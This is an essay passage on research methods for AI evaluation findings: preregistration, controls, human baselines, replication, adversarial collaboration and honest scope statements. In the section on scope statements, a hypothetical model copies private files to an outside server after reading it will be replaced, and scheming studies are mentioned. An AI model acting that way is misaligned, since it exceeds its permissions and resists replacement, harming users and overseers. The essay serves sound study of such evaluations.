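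METR's size affects what it can find more than whether it is honest. A problem that six people find at Anthropic is as real as if 600 had found it, but it is much less reassuring when six people find nothing than when 600 do. The chief executive's views on open borders should not change anyone's estimate of what Claude can do.

These adjustments matter more for the November assessment, where readers largely have to take METR's word, than for METR's May objections to the survey, which anyone can check against the survey results. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science did not yet support talk of outsiders "verifying" safety, and that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. METR's influence depends partly on people trusting its judgment, so she was arguing against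 her employer's interest.

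## How researchers can make findings harder to dismiss or overclaim

Ajeya Cotra's complaint about opaque judgment applies to a good deal of AI research. When readers can't check a finding, they have to decide how far to trust its source, and boosters and skeptics will often decide differently. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking readers to take less on trust. Several methods come from medicine and psychology, where people have had time to find out how well they work.

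### Fixing the plan in advance

Critics of an AI experiment may suspect that the researchers kept changing the prompt until the model misbehaved. This is easy to do, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. She ran 2,430 versions of the test, varying choices such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of extreme answers. Depending on the version, the models anchored as people do, didn't anchor, or did the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a solid finding.

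Preregistration should make findings harder to dismiss or overclaim. Researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data, so that readers can compare the plan with the results. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before the results are known. *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that over 300 journals offer this. Deciding early keeps journals from rejecting studies because their results are dull, which is a serious problem in medicine. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

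The evidence for registered reports is much better than the evidence for preregistration alone. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary studies, and found that far fewer of the registered reports supported their first hypothesis. *Registered reports* describes a similar difference in parapsychology. But when van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones, they found almost no difference:

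| Share of positive results | Ordinary studies | Studies with a plan fixed in advance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychology, registered reports (first hypothesis only) | 96% | 44% |
| Parapsychology, registered reports (all tests) | 28.4% | 8.4% |
| Psychology, preregistration alone (all hypotheses) | 68% | 69% |

The two figures for ordinary psychology studies differ partly because the researchers counted different things. In parapsychology, 8.4% of 131 tests were significant. Chance alone makes about 5% of tests significant at the usual threshold, which is close enough that the result is consistent with there being no telepathy.

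Preregistration alone may do little because many plans are vague, and researchers don't always follow them. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test results from economics trials. An earlier version of the paper reported that preregistration made no meaningful difference unless it came with a complete analysis plan. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study of clinical trials in which only 13% reported exactly the outcomes they had registered.

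None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to a method. People who choose registered reports may test riskier ideas, so some of the drop from 96% to 44% may not be due to bias.

Preregistration seems to have only modest drawbacks. Van den Akker and colleagues found that journals took about as long to review preregistered studies as others (258 days against 269). Some scientists worry that fixed plans discourage original work, but *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than ordinary papers and no less creative. Delay is a bigger problem in AI research, because a lab that finds a dangerous ability in a model it plans to release next month can't wait for a journal to approve its study plan. The lab can still post the plan publicly before running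 the final test.

Preregistration is also easier to fake in AI research, because someone studying an existing model can run the whole experiment in private, keep the version that worked and then "preregister" it. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, though a dishonest researcher could still lie about this. Vaccaro also wants them to register the exact wording, the model version and the rule for handling refusals.

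Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter rule: register the plan, then run it on the first suitable model released afterward, since nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. They tested the idea on questions with known answers, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. They assumed that none were, because the public had no capable chatbots then. On this task, 73.9% of the set-ups that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next. The figure was 72.7% on a task about food diaries, so roughly a quarter of the false results would still have survived on each task.

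This rule suits claims about language models in general, but it can't settle whether Claude Mythos 5 in particular attacks real systems, because the next model may behave better.

### Controls for the standard objections

To answer the objection that a scenario pushed the model into misbehaving, researchers need a control as well as the scenario itself, because preregistration doesn't address that objection. The control could be a neutral version with the same emails but no news of a shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues found that many studies of scheming lacked this kind of control. Adding one doubles the number of runs, which is usually cheap. The comparison still doesn't show how the model would behave in a real office, because both versions are artificial.

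Another objection is that a frightening transcript is a fluke. One transcript proves that something can happen, but readers need to know how many runs the researchers did to judge how often it happens. The same goes for reassuring results. If a model has a probability *p* of misbehaving in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple rule:

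*highest plausible rate after n clean runs ≈ 3/n*

After 100 test runs without an incident, the true incident rate could still be 3%. After 3,000, it could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 incidents a day in a system used a million times a day. Both figures hold only if the test runs resemble real use.

Claims that AI is "superhuman", or that it fails at things a child can do, need a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports that introduced tests of how well AI answers questions about images, and found that 52 gave no human score. The researchers then gave the same 960 questions to people and to 20 AI models. Thirteen of the models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

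On one test of small details in large images, the published human score was 98.95%, but participants in a newer study by Kang and colleagues scored only 60.6%, even under the easiest conditions. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to make out such small details on a fixed-size screen. A booster and a skeptic could each quote a different score and both be accurate, so researchers need to describe what participants were allowed to do as well as how they scored.

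Human baselines are expensive. This one took 153 people and 35,136 answers, and a test of expert skills would need experts, whose time costs far more.

### Publishing transcripts and code

If researchers publish every transcript, critics can check whether the quoted ones are typical and find honest mistakes. Apple's researchers described their river-crossing puzzles in enough detail for Lawsen to show that some were impossible to solve.

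Open code lets other people rerun the final experiment, but as Vaccaro points out, it doesn't show them the versions the researchers tried and dropped. It therefore works best with preregistration.

AI companies could improve how they report tests of their models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with that standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently. They were weak on example questions and on how the testers had got the models to perform.

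Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. Developers may train new models on published test questions, which ruins the test, and a transcript of a successful attack may help other attackers. A company can instead show everything to an outside reviewer, but readers then have to trust the reviewer, as with METR's redacted reviews of Anthropic.

*Doctors cast skeptical eye on pharma-backed studies* (O'Reilly, 2012) reported that the medical journal JAMA required an independent academic statistician to check the analysis of industry-sponsored trials before publication. That year, a group of journal editors and drug company representatives also recommended publishing all results promptly, including negative ones. It's unclear how much such measures restore trust. The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment discounted rigorous company trials about as much as sloppy ones, so better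 methods alone probably won't win over people who distrust an AI company.

### Who should repeat the experiment

Repeating an experiment helps most when someone else does it, and the earlier model of source reliability shows by how much. Its doubtful reader went from 10% to 25% after a lab reported that an AI model was dangerous, with *r* (the chance that the lab is reliable) and *a* (the chance that an unreliable lab would report danger) both at 0.5. What the reader should believe after another report of danger depends on who makes it:

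| Source of the next report | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same lab | 1.67 | 36% |
| A second source, trusted as much as the lab was at first (*r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.5) | 3 | 50% |
| A trusted source, against its interest (*r* = 0.8, *a* = 0.2) | 21 | 88% |

When both reports come from the same lab, it is easiest to consider them together. If the model is dangerous, a reliable lab will report danger twice, and an unreliable one will do so a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), so the probability of two reports is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. If the model is safe, only an unreliable lab would report danger twice, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The ratio is 5, which raises the reader's original odds from 1:9 to 5:9, or a probability of 36%. The first report alone had a ratio of 3, so the second multiplies the odds by only 5/3.

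A reader can update on a new source by multiplying the current odds by the source's likelihood ratio. A belief of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. An equally trusted source has a ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3, which makes the odds even. For the trusted source that would rather not report danger, the ratio is (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.84/0.04 = 21, which makes the odds 7 to 1, or 88%. With the extra trust but no interest either way (*a* = 0.5), the reader would reach 75%, and with the contrary interest but only ordinary trust (*r* = 0.5), 67%.

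The 36% figure assumes that an unreliable lab's second report doesn't depend on its first. If the lab would simply repeat itself, the second report adds no evidence and the reader should stay at 25%. The other two figures assume that the new source's reliability doesn't depend on the lab's, and that the two don't share a mistake. If the second team borrows the lab's software, and a bug in it makes every model look dangerous, the reader should again stay at 25%. So a team that repeats an experiment should first copy it exactly and then, if possible, build its own version.

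The best person to repeat an alarming experiment is therefore a competent skeptic of AI's dangers, and the best person to confirm an AI system's failure is a booster. A result they hoped for counts for less. Suppose the trusted source in the table reports that the model is safe, and that an unreliable source would report this 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favor of safety is then 6 rather than 21.

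A skeptic who thinks an experiment is silly has little reason to spend months repeating it, and replication is often harder than it looks. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50. None of the original papers described their experiments in enough detail to repeat them without further information. AI experiments are much easier to repeat if the researchers publish their prompts and code and the company keeps the model available.

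### Designing the test together

A skeptic who fails to reproduce an alarming result may be told they did the experiment badly. An adversarial collaboration, like the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, avoids this because both sides agree on the design beforehand. McQueen and Müller (2026) write in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method as an alternative to the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder.

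COGITATE, a project that compares theories of consciousness, has been described as the largest of its kind so far. Supporters of two theories agreed on predictions about the brain activity of people looking at images. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw an image. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when the image disappeared. The researchers tested 256 people and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. They didn't find the lasting synchronization and mostly didn't find the burst.

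Neither side gave up its theory, which is a common outcome. But the supporters had publicly committed to those predictions, so people with no stake in either theory could still learn something from the results. Such projects do sometimes end in agreement. In 2023 Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, who had published conflicting results on whether happiness stops rising above a certain income, wrote a joint paper that reconciled them.

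McQueen and Müller think it's unrealistic to expect anyone to abandon a theory when no experiment can decide the matter. They suggest a more modest goal, which is to get a theory's advocate to admit that it needs revising, or its critic to admit that a new argument answers the objection. Before raising objections, the critic has to state and defend the strongest version of the theory, while the advocate corrects any misunderstandings. McQueen and Müller spent several years trying this on each other's theories.

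This could suit the argument over whether to use words such as "scheming" for AI models, since people who agree about every transcript can still disagree about the word. It is too slow for a dispute about a model that its maker will replace in a few months.

### Press releases and loaded words

Even a careful study's findings can be exaggerated before they reach the public. In 2014 the psychologist Petroc Sumner and his colleagues compared 462 press releases about health research from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and the news coverage. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the papers did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Much of the exaggeration usually blamed on journalists was already in the universities' press releases.

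Press officers may fear that a cautious release will get no coverage. Sumner's group found little sign in 2014 that caution reduced coverage, and tested the question in a randomized trial published in 2019. Working with nine press offices, they toned down the claims in some of 312 releases and added explicit caveats about cause and effect to others. They found no evidence that either change reduced coverage. The changes had a small effect on the content of the news, partly because the press offices didn't always use the wording they had been assigned. All this research was about health, and a company launching an AI product has more to gain from exaggeration than a university does.

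Critics also object to words that make AI sound human. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such words change what people think. Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers asked about topics such as losing control of AI, losing jobs to it, and who is responsible for harm. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favored no difference between the two wordings, and on the other it was inconclusive.

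Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, so a single reading can change people's views. The information in the articles seems to have mattered more than whether they used words like "think".

The experiment had 815 participants and lasted a single session, and Hou and colleagues don't rule out that years of such language could have an effect. They also used general explanations of the technology, not reports of a model misbehaving. Still, researchers probably shouldn't expect replacing "decided" with "produced" to calm anyone down. A better reason to avoid saying that a model "wanted to survive" is that it's a factual claim they may not have tested.

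### Saying what a result does not show

The most common overclaim may be presenting results from particular models as conclusions about "AI." Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that tested language models and estimated that about half of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could check gave the date of the test. Someone who reads in 2026 that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not realize that the researchers tested a small, cheap model from 2024. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change with a better model.

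A scope statement helps to prevent this. It names the model, the date and the conditions, and then says which tempting conclusion the result doesn't support. For example, suppose researchers let an invented model called M-3 manage a company's email in a simulation. In 200 runs, the emails mentioned that another model would soon replace it. In another 200 runs, everything was the same except that the emails didn't mention this. M-3 copied private files to an outside server in 18 runs with the news and in 2 runs without it. The researchers could report this in several ways:

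| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Overclaimed | AI will betray its users to save itself. |
| Accurate | In a simulated office in October 2026, M-3 copied private files without permission in 9% of runs after reading that it would be replaced, and in 1% of runs otherwise. This does not show why it did so, how often it would happen in real use, or whether other models would do the same. |
| Underclaimed | A model made occasional errors in an artificial test, which tells us nothing about real AI systems. |

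The overclaimed version generalizes from one model to all AI, treats one simulation as a prediction, and adds a motive that nobody tested. The underclaimed version sounds cautious but is just as misleading. If the news had made no difference, a split as lopsided as 18 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments, so "occasional errors" is a poor description. The test is also relevant to real systems, because it shows that a model with access to private files can react badly to ordinary office news.

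The accurate version is too long for a headline, and people may drop its second sentence, as they dropped the context that METR put in the title of its chart on software developers. Researchers should therefore write their own short version that leaves out a lot but is still true, such as "One AI model took private files more often when told it would be replaced".

### How far facts can persuade

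This effort is worthwhile only if people respond to evidence they don't like, and *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that they do. In two experiments, 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and most then discussed it with an AI system that argued against it. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

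The AI's persuasiveness did not detectably change when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, or when its answers were half as long. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's beliefs had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with little trust in it still moved by about 11 points, which is encouraging for any source whose audience distrusts it.

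The results may not apply to arguments about AI, though. The researchers chose beliefs for which strong counterevidence usually exists, and nobody has comparable evidence about whether AI will be dangerous in 2040. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project exchanged facts for eight weeks and hardly changed their views. People who sign up for online surveys also have less to lose by changing their minds than someone who has built a career on a view of AI. Even among the conspiracy believers in the first experiment, only 16.5% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

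Costello and colleagues note that their no-evidence condition removed several things at once, including specific facts and citations, so they can't say which mattered most. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation can sway people even when the evidence stays the same.

Facts should help most in disputes about what happened in a particular experiment, provided the relevant facts exist. The success of tailored messages also suggests that researchers should answer the specific objection a critic has made. A critic who thinks the M-3 test was rigged needs to see the 200 neutral runs. If the critic instead thinks the lab wanted publicity, more detail about the method may not help, and the critic needs to hear from a different lab.

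### A procedure for readers

Readers can guard against both mistakes without statistical training. The fourth step reduced bias in a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, but nobody seems to have tested the rest of this exact procedure.

1. **Write the claim down.** Include the model and the conditions, and note how likely you thought it was before you saw the result. "M-3 takes files more often when it learns it will be replaced" is a different claim from "AI is dangerous".
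2. **Find the numbers.** Look for how many runs there were, how many showed the behavior, and what happened in the neutral runs or when people did the same task.
3. **Ask how likely the result would be if the claim were false.** If you suspect another explanation, such as a leading prompt, check whether the researchers tested it.
4. **Imagine the opposite result.** Would you have accepted the same method if it had pointed the other way?
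5. **Use the source only for what you can't check.** Ask which result would have suited it, and discount the finding once, not twice.
6. **Decide what would change your mind.** Name a result and who would have to report it, then look again when someone repeats the experiment.
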